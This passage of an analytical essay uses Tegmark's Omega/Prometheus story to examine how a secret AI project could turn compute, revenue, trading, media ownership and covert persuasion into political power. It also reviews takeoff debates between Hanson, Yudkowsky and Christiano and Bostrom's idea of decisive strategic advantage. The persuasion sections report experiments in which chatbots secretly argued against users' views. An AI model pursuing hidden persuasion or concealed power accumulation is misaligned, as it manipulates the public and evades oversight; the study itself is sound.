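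Films suit the Omegas better because an extra copy costs almost nothing, but sales are now limited by the audience's time. To take in $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode, the site has to sell 204 million episodes a day, or about 150 million hours of viewing. Between the first and third months, its income grows tenfold, doubling about every 18 days, more than 50 times slower than the doubling on the first weekend. Spending more on production would do little to speed up this growth, because people need time to hear about the site and watch the films.

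### Renting, buying and building computers

Money can still speed up Prometheus's improvement if it buys computing power. Renting is the quickest way to get it, since a cloud company can start a server within minutes if it has one free. In the spring of 2026, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost about $2 an hour, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* At that price, $1 million a day would rent about 21,000 chips around the clock, and $100 million a day would rent about 2.1 million.

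The Omegas might not be able to find that many. Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, and that all the computing power in the world could run about 100 million of them. That would be equivalent to about 10 million H100s. The Omegas would want a fifth of these, and would have to outbid the customers already using them.

Competition for chips was already raising prices when Todd wrote. The cost of renting computing power had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but it had risen by 30 per cent in the previous four months. Better AI earns more money, but it also makes other buyers willing to pay more for the chips that run it. Todd thinks that if AI could fully replace remote workers, the price could approach a typical white-collar wage in the United States, about $50 an hour. At that price, the Omegas' $100 million a day would rent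 only 83,000 chips.

A company that buys its own chips no longer depends on spare cloud capacity, but it has to wait for factories to make them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from earlier in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. A company that owned 1 per cent of this capacity and doubled its holdings every three months would need the world's entire capacity within three years. After that, it could grow no faster than factories added new capacity.

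The chips also need buildings and electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 2.1 million of them would use nearly 1,500 megawatts before cooling, about one and a half times the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a large project may still need its own power station. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the lead time for new power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permit delays. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which was among the fastest, took ten months.

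Local opposition can stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. Prometheus designs the Omegas' data centres to be built as quickly as possible, but it uses off-the-shelf hardware, so they would have to wait for chips like everyone else.

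### More copies or a better system

New chips can run more copies of an existing AI or help to make a better one. Copies can start work immediately, but they earn nothing extra in a saturated market. If the Omegas' programs already transcribe every recording on Mechanical Turk, another thousand copies will have nothing to transcribe. A better version could take on the other half of the task categories and perhaps double the income. The film also required a more capable AI, because transcription programs could not have made it, however many were running.

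Cunningham and colleagues compare the value of quantity and quality by treating the amount of useful AI labour as

K × C^γ

*K* is the computing power available for running AI, which determines the number of copies. *C* is capability, measured as *e* raised to the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, and γ (gamma) is the weight of quality relative to quantity. Earlier research implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra point on the index is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points, which would be equivalent to roughly 9 to 90 times as many copies.

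The range is wide, and the value of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. But even the low end suggests that a company should put a good deal of its new computing power into training. Training takes months, though, and a larger model usually costs more to run. Todd notes that Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times as much as its predecessor, so the same budget runs about a fifth as many copies.

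### The loop through customers

The software loop can run on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add loops in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which improves the AI further. These loops can operate within one company or across a whole economy. Economic growth also generates more training data.

They show that progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1. The values in the table are a rough illustration, which assumes that staff and computing power each account for half of research effort and leaves out data. *v* is the proportional rise in revenue from each extra point on the capability index, so *v* = 0.05 means that revenue rises by about 5 per cent per point.

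| Channel | How it works | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Better AI helps to find better algorithms | 0.28 |
| Training | Better AI earns money for larger training runs | 6.5*v* |
| Research compute | Better AI earns money for experiments and for running AI researchers | 3.25*v* |

The total is 0.28 + 9.75*v*, which exceeds 1 when *v* is above about 0.074. To reach that threshold, revenue would have had to slightly more than triple over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. By Todd's count, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 alone. On these figures, the combined loop looks strong enough to keep accelerating.

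That conclusion is probably too generous. Some of the new revenue came from customers who were just discovering what existing models could do, and *v* should include only the revenue that better models brought in. The condition also assumes that computing power grows in proportion to revenue, but the world's AI computing capacity has grown more slowly than these companies' revenue. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the strength of the economic loops and list this as future work.

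Even a strong economic loop can be slow. A company has to sell its new model, collect the money, order chips, build somewhere to put them and train the next model. If sales take six months, construction a year and training three months, one turn takes 21 months. A software loop that takes three months per generation would complete seven turns in that time. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the software loop partly for this reason.

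### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue tripled, an annual rate of 81-fold (3⁴ = 81). Todd thinks no company of that size has ever grown faster. Even at that rate, Anthropic's revenue took about two months to double, roughly 170 times as long as the Omegas' money took to double on the first weekend.

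Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep this up, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers. The Omegas had the opposite problem on Mechanical Turk, where they could rent all the servers they wanted but ran out of work.

Anthropic's rise also makes the whole industry appear to speed up. By Todd's count, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth can rise even if no company speeds up, because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total each year. If one company triples its revenue every year and another grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in a year when the faster one starts with a tenth of it, and 6.5-fold when it starts with half.

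Todd leaves open what happens once Anthropic earns most of the revenue. If it could still grow tenfold a year, the industry's growth really would accelerate. But if it had grown partly by taking market share from OpenAI, it would eventually have little left to take, and its growth might fall to OpenAI's rate.

The Omegas pay for their growth out of sales, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors provide most of the money that leading AI companies spend. The investors base their decisions on what they expect the companies to earn later.

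Investors can speed up the economic loop, since their money lets a company order chips before its customers have paid for anything. They can also interrupt it if they begin to doubt future sales, because the company might then have to cancel its next data centre even though its models are still improving.

There is much less sign of a loop in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also cite evidence that chatbots are worth far more to their users than companies earn from them, and AI companies can't spend that extra value on chips. Spending on AI also can't outgrow the economy for long. If it began at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year, it would take up all of it in just over four years.

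### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion", in which physical production speeds up once AI and robots can do nearly all skilled work. In the past, a company that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to operate them. Robots could mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots, so each generation of factories could build a larger one. This growth would also supply the chips and power stations whose scarcity limits the economic loop.

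In their example, a set of automated factories can build another set of the same size in two years. If three-quarters of the factories build more factories and the rest make other goods, the total grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

They get a faster estimate from the price of robots. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. A robot that worked almost around the clock could do the work of five employees who earn $50,000 each, so it would bring in $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and other costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another. Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. If their price fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total production, as the price of solar panels has, each robot would cost about $2,500 once factories were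 making a billion a year.

The six-month figure depends on the price of the robots' work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect investment to pour in "until the market saturates", but prices would start to fall before then. If competition between robots cut the value of the work by 80 per cent, each $100,000 robot would bring in $50,000 a year, cost $25,000 a year to run and take four years to pay for itself. Cheaper robots would shorten that period, so the speed of the expansion depends on whether the cost of robots falls faster than the price of their work.

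Raw materials set a more distant limit. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much. The panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the amount in all known and estimated deposits. They argue that the earth's crust contains far more copper at low concentrations, and that better technology could extract or replace it.

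The Omegas rule out robotic factories, so Prometheus has to plan its new hardware around how quickly human engineers can learn each technique. This takes two years, during which money that doubled every eight hours would double more than 2,000 times.

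## Turning information into influence and money

While engineers spend two years learning to build better hardware, the Omegas use Prometheus's other knowledge to win customers and, later, elections. This kind of informational leverage has four sources.

| Source | How it pays | What wears it away |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | Trading profits, and better decisions about what to make | Trades move prices, and rivals' forecasts improve |
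| Private discoveries | New products, early investments, and a say in how others respond | Other people find the same thing, or a product gives it away |
| Knowledge of customers | Products that suit people better than a rival's | Tastes change, and customers can take their records elsewhere |
| Persuasion | Sales, donations and votes | People forget, stop listening or hear the other side |

### Knowing something first

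The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that early knowledge can make its owner rich without benefiting anybody else. Suppose a trader learns on Monday that Friday's harvest report will be bad. She buys wheat and sells it after the price rises. Her profit comes from the people who sold to her too cheaply, and the amount of wheat stays the same. Society gains only if the early warning changes what people do, for example by leading farmers to plant more.

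Hirshleifer applied the same reasoning to inventors. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, made cotton far more profitable to grow, but Whitney struggled to enforce his patent. He could instead have bought land suitable for cotton before he revealed the machine. He would then have wanted to publicize it, because the land would gain value only once other people believed the machine worked. An AI company that knew what its next model could do might similarly bet on the industries the model would help or hurt, where the law allowed.

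In the version of the story that Nautilus printed, the Omegas' first idea after Mechanical Turk is "to make a killing on the stock market". But new rules have limited the use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and the team expects to earn much more by selling its own products. Trading comes up again only near the end, when investment firms find that their algorithms now do worse than funds that track the market, as if somebody always outsmarted them.

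The Omegas would have had trouble investing a fortune in shares even without the new rules, because a large buyer pushes up the price. Suppose a share costs $100, and Prometheus correctly predicts that it will be worth $110 after next week's news. Each million shares the Omegas buy raises the price by $1, because they have to offer more to attract new sellers. They pay an average of $100.50 a share for the first million and make $9.5 million. For the tenth million they pay an average of $109.50 and make only $0.5 million. The ten purchases cost $1.05 billion and earn $50 million. An eleventh would lose money, so the Omegas could earn only $50 million from this forecast even if they had $100 billion to invest.

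If the gap between price and true value is *g* dollars, and each million shares bought raises the price by *k* dollars, the most the Omegas can earn is *g*²/(2*k*) million dollars. Doubling the gap quadruples the profit, so a trader with plenty of money gains more from a better forecast than from more money. Other traders watch for unusual buying, and if they guess that somebody knows something, they buy too and the price reaches $110 sooner. The Omegas could hide their purchases by spreading them over many days, but the news might come out first.

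A forecast keeps more of its value when its owner can use it without trading on it. The Omegas can keep most of the gain from Prometheus's predictions about audiences and engineers because acting on them doesn't immediately make films or engineers more expensive.

### AI forecasters and traders

ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, measures how accurately AI models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. Its measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public. In a contest run by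 the forecasting site Metaculus that summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap has probably narrowed.

Matching superforecasters wouldn't guarantee a trading profit. A market price already reflects the opinions of many people with money at stake, some of them very well informed. An AI profits only if it knows something the price doesn't yet reflect, and if its estimate differs from the price by enough to cover the cost of trading.

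In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 began Alpha Arena, a contest in which six leading models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model about 5 per cent. The other four lost between about 30 and 63 per cent, and the group lost more than a quarter of its money overall. The models could trade with borrowed money, which magnifies the effects of both luck and skill, and one short contest isn't enough to tell the two apart. The results show that general capability didn't make an AI a reliable trader in 2025, but they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. A firm with a profitable AI trader would also have good reason to keep it secret, so the best systems may never appear in a public contest.

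### Selling a secret

Someone who can't profit from a discovery by trading might try to sell it. Kenneth Arrow explained the difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't tell what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it. If the Omegas described a new battery in enough detail to convince a manufacturer, the manufacturer might be able to build it without them.

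Sellers can get around this problem in several ways, but each has a drawback. A patent lets an inventor reveal an idea and still stop others from using it, but it expires, and rivals can read it and look for another way to get the same result. A forecaster can publish predictions to prove their quality and then charge for later ones, but this requires giving predictions away for months. A company can sell a product instead of the idea behind it, though a competitor may buy one and take it apart.

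The Omegas patent Prometheus's inventions through intermediaries and sell products based on them. They keep computer hardware for Prometheus instead of selling it, which brings in no direct income but prevents competitors from learning from it.

### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They would not explain what the weaknesses were. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and which the US standards agency chose to withstand future quantum computers.

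The companies are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

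Governments responded before the companies had spoken publicly about their part in it. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Anthropic published.

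Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its American partners through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). The NCSC advised organisations to act urgently, in line with the timetable it had already set. Edoardo Persichetti, an academic who has worked on mathematical cryptography, called the American warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

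Arrow's problem applies to warnings as well as sales. Banks and hospitals can't judge how urgent the danger is without details, but the details would help attackers. The banks and hospitals therefore have to rely on the companies and on governments that have seen the evidence, which makes Whitehouse's confirmation especially valuable.

The companies gained influence from the discovery without selling it. They helped decide what the public would learn, and within days governments on both sides of the Atlantic were urging organisations to change their computer systems for reasons that outsiders couldn't check. The companies used this influence to give defenders more time, but an owner with worse intentions could have kept the discovery secret.

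Secrecy can't preserve such an advantage for long. Two companies made discoveries of this kind independently, and they warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. The knowledge also becomes less useful as more systems move to the new standards. Anthropic has been more open about discoveries that put nobody at risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

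### What customers reveal

A company with many customers has information that no library could provide. The Omegas' streaming site could record which episodes people finish and where they stop watching. Later, their online courses adapt to what each student already knows, and Prometheus keeps refining its business plan as more data comes in.

Each extra customer adds less to this kind of knowledge. If 10,000 viewers try an episode and half of them finish it, the company can estimate the share of its whole audience that would finish to within about one percentage point. With a million viewers, a hundred times as many, the estimate is only ten times as precise, to within about a tenth of a point. A large audience helps more with small groups, such as Finnish-speaking teenagers who like detective stories, about whom a small company would know almost nothing.

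Customers can also take some of this knowledge with them when they switch companies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted participants to switch easily to a chatbot built for the experiment. They asked those who already used AI to have their usual chatbot write a document about their preferences for the new one to use. A rival company could win customers the same way, and the first company's records would then give it little advantage.

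Prometheus's access to such information is one of the less consistent parts of the story. The Omegas' news service pays the public for tips, but many stories it credits to "citizen journalists" come from Prometheus, which finds them by monitoring the internet in real time. To do that, a system that began in a sealed room would need a constant flow of fresh data, and Tegmark doesn't explain who brings it in.

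### From cartoons to elections

The Omegas' entertainment business gives them an enormous audience as well as money. Their free news channels carry no advertisements and lose money on purpose. They pay journalists very well, cover local affairs thoroughly and expose real scandals. In politically divided countries, the Omegas run a separate channel for each side, and the channels appear to have different owners. Where a government censors the news, the Omegas comply to stay in business.

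Competitors can't make a profit against a richer company that gives its product away, so many sell their channels, often to buyers that the Omegas secretly control. After about two years, the Omegas' channels are the most trusted in the world, and the team begins to use them for persuasion. Films and documentaries dramatise nuclear war, and the channels often feature scientists who favour disarmament. Likeable characters from an enemy country begin to appear in popular series. The online courses include "persuasion sequences", in which each video changes the viewer's mind a little and makes them want to watch the next.

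The plan assumes that an AI can persuade people better than human campaigners can, that people won't notice its purpose, and that small changes in opinion add up. Recent experiments support the first assumption much better than the other two.

### One open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

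The human persuaders had strong incentives. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
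| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters still lost, even though they had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

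AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver, and less from insight into the person it is talking to. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing when a partner said something false, so a truthful persuader would have little advantage over an untruthful one, at least within a single conversation.

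In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Persuasion can therefore raise money as well as change opinions, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving away a month's wages.

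Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Eight weeks of hints

Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to a new chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the chatbot without those instructions, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot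 openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support, as in a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

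A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so a shift of 0.034 is tiny. The 1-point change in support could easily be zero. The 21-point change is larger than the 13 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly because the two were counted differently. A move of 0.49 on a scale from one to five is about 12 per cent of the scale's length. Many participants must have been close to the line between supporting and not supporting, so a moderate change of opinion carried them across it.

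The hidden method was about ten times weaker. A factor of about two came from its limited reach. After five weeks, only a third of participants had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it. The remaining factor of about five came from the weakness of the hints. After allowing for missed exposure, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who did hear the argument.

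The chatbot's hidden arguments totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation that included them, compared with 212 words when it argued openly. This fits the finding that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, which is hard to do in a passing remark. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested many natural openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those with few, but they didn't change their minds any more than the others did.

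Participants who had received the hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A cruder attempt would be easier to spot. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and this was soon in the news.

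### Can hidden influence build up?

If a hidden campaign gained 1 point every eight weeks and none of the change faded, it would gain about 6.5 points in a year, which could decide most close elections. But opinions also drift back. Most of the British follow-up answers came about ten months after the conversations. If opinions faded at the average rate implied by those answers, people would lose about 30 per cent of any change every eight weeks, and the campaign would level off at a little over 3 points, however long it ran. Even that estimate may be too high, because weekly surveys during the American experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

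Open persuasion needs a much smaller audience than hidden persuasion. If one voter in 20 had one open conversation just before an election and moved by 21 points, the result would shift by about 1 point. A hidden campaign like the one in the experiment would have to reach every voter for eight weeks to have the same effect. A company that wanted quick results would therefore do better to argue openly, but its users, competitors and regulators could then see what it was doing.

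The Omegas might avoid part of this trade-off, because they hide who is arguing rather than the argument. A documentary about nuclear war can present its full case. Viewers know what view it promotes, but they don't know that the same owner made the news, the drama series and the course they watched that week. The experiment with hidden arguments didn't test the effect of hiding the source. Independent auditors can notice a new bias in a chatbot by comparing its answers over time, but they would find it harder to connect hundreds of channels with different registered owners.

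The Omegas' films and news also solve the problem of reach, since people choose to watch them for hours. But a viewer can't question a documentary, and one-way messages generally persuade less than conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. The Omegas' channels might work more like advertising on a very large scale than like conversation.

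There is also little evidence that years spent earning trust would add as much influence as the story assumes. In the American experiment, the hidden arguments had a larger effect on people who already trusted the chatbot, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and four weeks of using a new chatbot is very different from two years of watching excellent news. Few people had firm views on the policy, which should also have made the chatbot's task easier. On the other hand, the researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it specially to persuade, so a determined company could do more.

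Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the most persuasive models, the companies that build them could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A company could do this by having its models refuse one side's requests, without adding any hidden arguments. The Omegas have similar power over their channels, because they decide whose case viewers hear.

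The Omegas also use material benefits to win support. Their companies pay for schools, health care and jobs, and polls show that most voters think their lives are improving. In the story, the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4 per cent of the world's income, so the Omegas can win their votes with a modest share of the profits. But 4 per cent of world income is about $4 trillion a year. The media business takes in $100 million a day, or about $36.5 billion a year, and giving all of it away would raise those people's incomes by less than 1 per cent.

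## Whether one system can pull far ahead of the rest

The Omegas can afford to give away some of their profits because nobody else sells what Prometheus makes. They have the only capable AI in the world, and they keep it secret. A second team with a similar AI would cut their income even if that team never learned that the Omegas existed.

### What a sole supplier can charge

Suppose people charge $100 for a job that an AI can do with $10 of computing. If only one seller has such an AI, it can charge $99 and keep $89. Suppose a second seller then gets an equally good AI and offers the job for $80. The first seller lowers its price to $60, because earning $50 is better than earning nothing. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price is close to $10, when the customer gets nearly all of the $90 that the AI saves.

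A weaker competitor lowers the better seller's price less. If the competitor's AI also costs $10 per attempt but succeeds only one time in four, each finished job costs the competitor $40 on average, so the better seller can charge almost $40.

| Cheapest competitor | Highest price the better seller can charge | Profit per job | Income per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at $100 | Just under $100 | About $90 | $10 |
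| A much weaker AI, at $40 | Just under $40 | About $30 | $4 |
| A slightly weaker AI, at $12 | Just under $12 | About $2 | $1.20 |
| An equally good AI, at $10 | $10 | Nothing | $1 |

Once a second AI is for sale, a seller's profit therefore depends on its lead over the next-best AI rather than its lead over people. If customers pay after eight hours and the seller reinvests everything, its money doubles in under two and a half hours in the first row and in 30 hours in the third.

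Prices fall this far only if the sellers can get enough chips to serve everyone. When chips are scarce, the sellers bid against each other for them, and much of the saving goes to the chips' owners. Customers may also pay extra for a small difference in quality. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at the same price per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Opus 58 points and Kimi 55, so Anthropic was charging double per token for a three-point lead. However, a model that needs fewer tokens may finish a job for less.

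### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in late 2008 about whether a single project could get far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one AI would leave everything else far behind. Hanson also thought that growth might speed up enormously, but he expected the whole world to speed up together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which many different people made the improvements that led from gears to steam engines to railways.

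Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for millions of dollars. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Tegmark published essentially the same plan, carried out by the Omegas, nine years later. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

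The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team had plenty of big insights but lacked the thousands of small ones that a large community of builders and users accumulates.

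Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the human brains that did the inventing, whereas an AI might rewrite itself down to its machine code. Hanson answered that being able to change one's own design doesn't mean knowing how to change it usefully. He also complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own untested theory, while economists had spent decades checking theirs. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's economic model of machine labour didn't consider minds faster than human ones.

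Hanson counted three great jumps in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans left other apes far behind because apes couldn't copy human language. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, because people could copy their neighbours and companies could hire their rivals' engineers. Hanson therefore expected the next jump to be worldwide, unless AI projects turned out to share as little with each other as humans and chimpanzees do.

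Yudkowsky later asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. He and Hanson therefore agreed that leaks hold a leader back, but disagreed about how much knowledge would leak from a self-improving AI. Hanson had listed more than a dozen influences on how far the best competitor gets ahead, and several of them differ between the Omega story and today's AI industry.

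| Influence | Effect on the leader | The Omegas | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of information | Rivals copy it | Very few | Researchers change jobs, and some companies publish their models |
| Shared designs | Copied ideas are easier to use | Prometheus keeps redesigning itself | Most language models are transformers |
| Dependence on suppliers | Others share its gains | They develop their own hardware | Most need chips from the same few makers |
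| Action against monopolies | Governments limit its power | Shell companies hide the owner | Regulators know who the leaders are |

In 2008, J. Storrs Hall took a third position between these two. As *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* explains, Hall thought that an AI would do better to specialise and trade than to improve every part of itself alone, because the rest of the economy keeps producing better ideas too. But AIs that think faster than people could exchange ideas with each other much faster than with people. They would then prefer to trade among themselves, and the whole group could take off, leaving people far behind without any single AI getting far ahead of the others.

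Some of these forecasts have held up poorly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks very unlikely. Yudkowsky has said that simple designs with more computing power worked surprisingly well, so an AI might reach human level before any explosive self-improvement begins. Hanson later remarked, as quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, that machine-learning systems seem "relatively close to each other in their abilities", and this has held up better. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google were within five points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index.

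### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made an influential case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would involve unusually fast growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while at a more familiar 3 per cent it takes about 23 years.

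Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be worth a fortune, so many companies would compete to make and use it. By the time an extraordinary AI appeared, its owner would face rivals and governments with slightly weaker AIs of their own. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is brilliant at it. In Tegmark's story, slightly worse versions of Prometheus must have existed in the months before the launch, yet no other company had anything like them.

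Human evolution seems to show that a modest change can bring a large jump in power. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but people have become vastly more powerful. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could suddenly produce a large gain in that ability. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities at every step and are unlikely to miss such a large gain. Yudkowsky thought they could easily miss one. He also expected regulation and habit to keep weaker AIs out of much of the economy, so the crucial system might arrive before economic output had risen much.

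By late 2026 there was evidence for both views. AI's abilities have risen through a long series of models from competing companies, as Christiano expected. But AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while most executives still report no effect on their firms' productivity, and that combination fits Yudkowsky's picture better. A government that waited for the economy to double in four years before acting might be too late.

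### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a project can get one depends on how far ahead it is and how long the takeoff to superintelligence lasts. In past races for important technologies, the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, for example, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. If the takeoff lasts only days or weeks, a rival a few months behind won't have started by the time the leader finishes. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could have either result.

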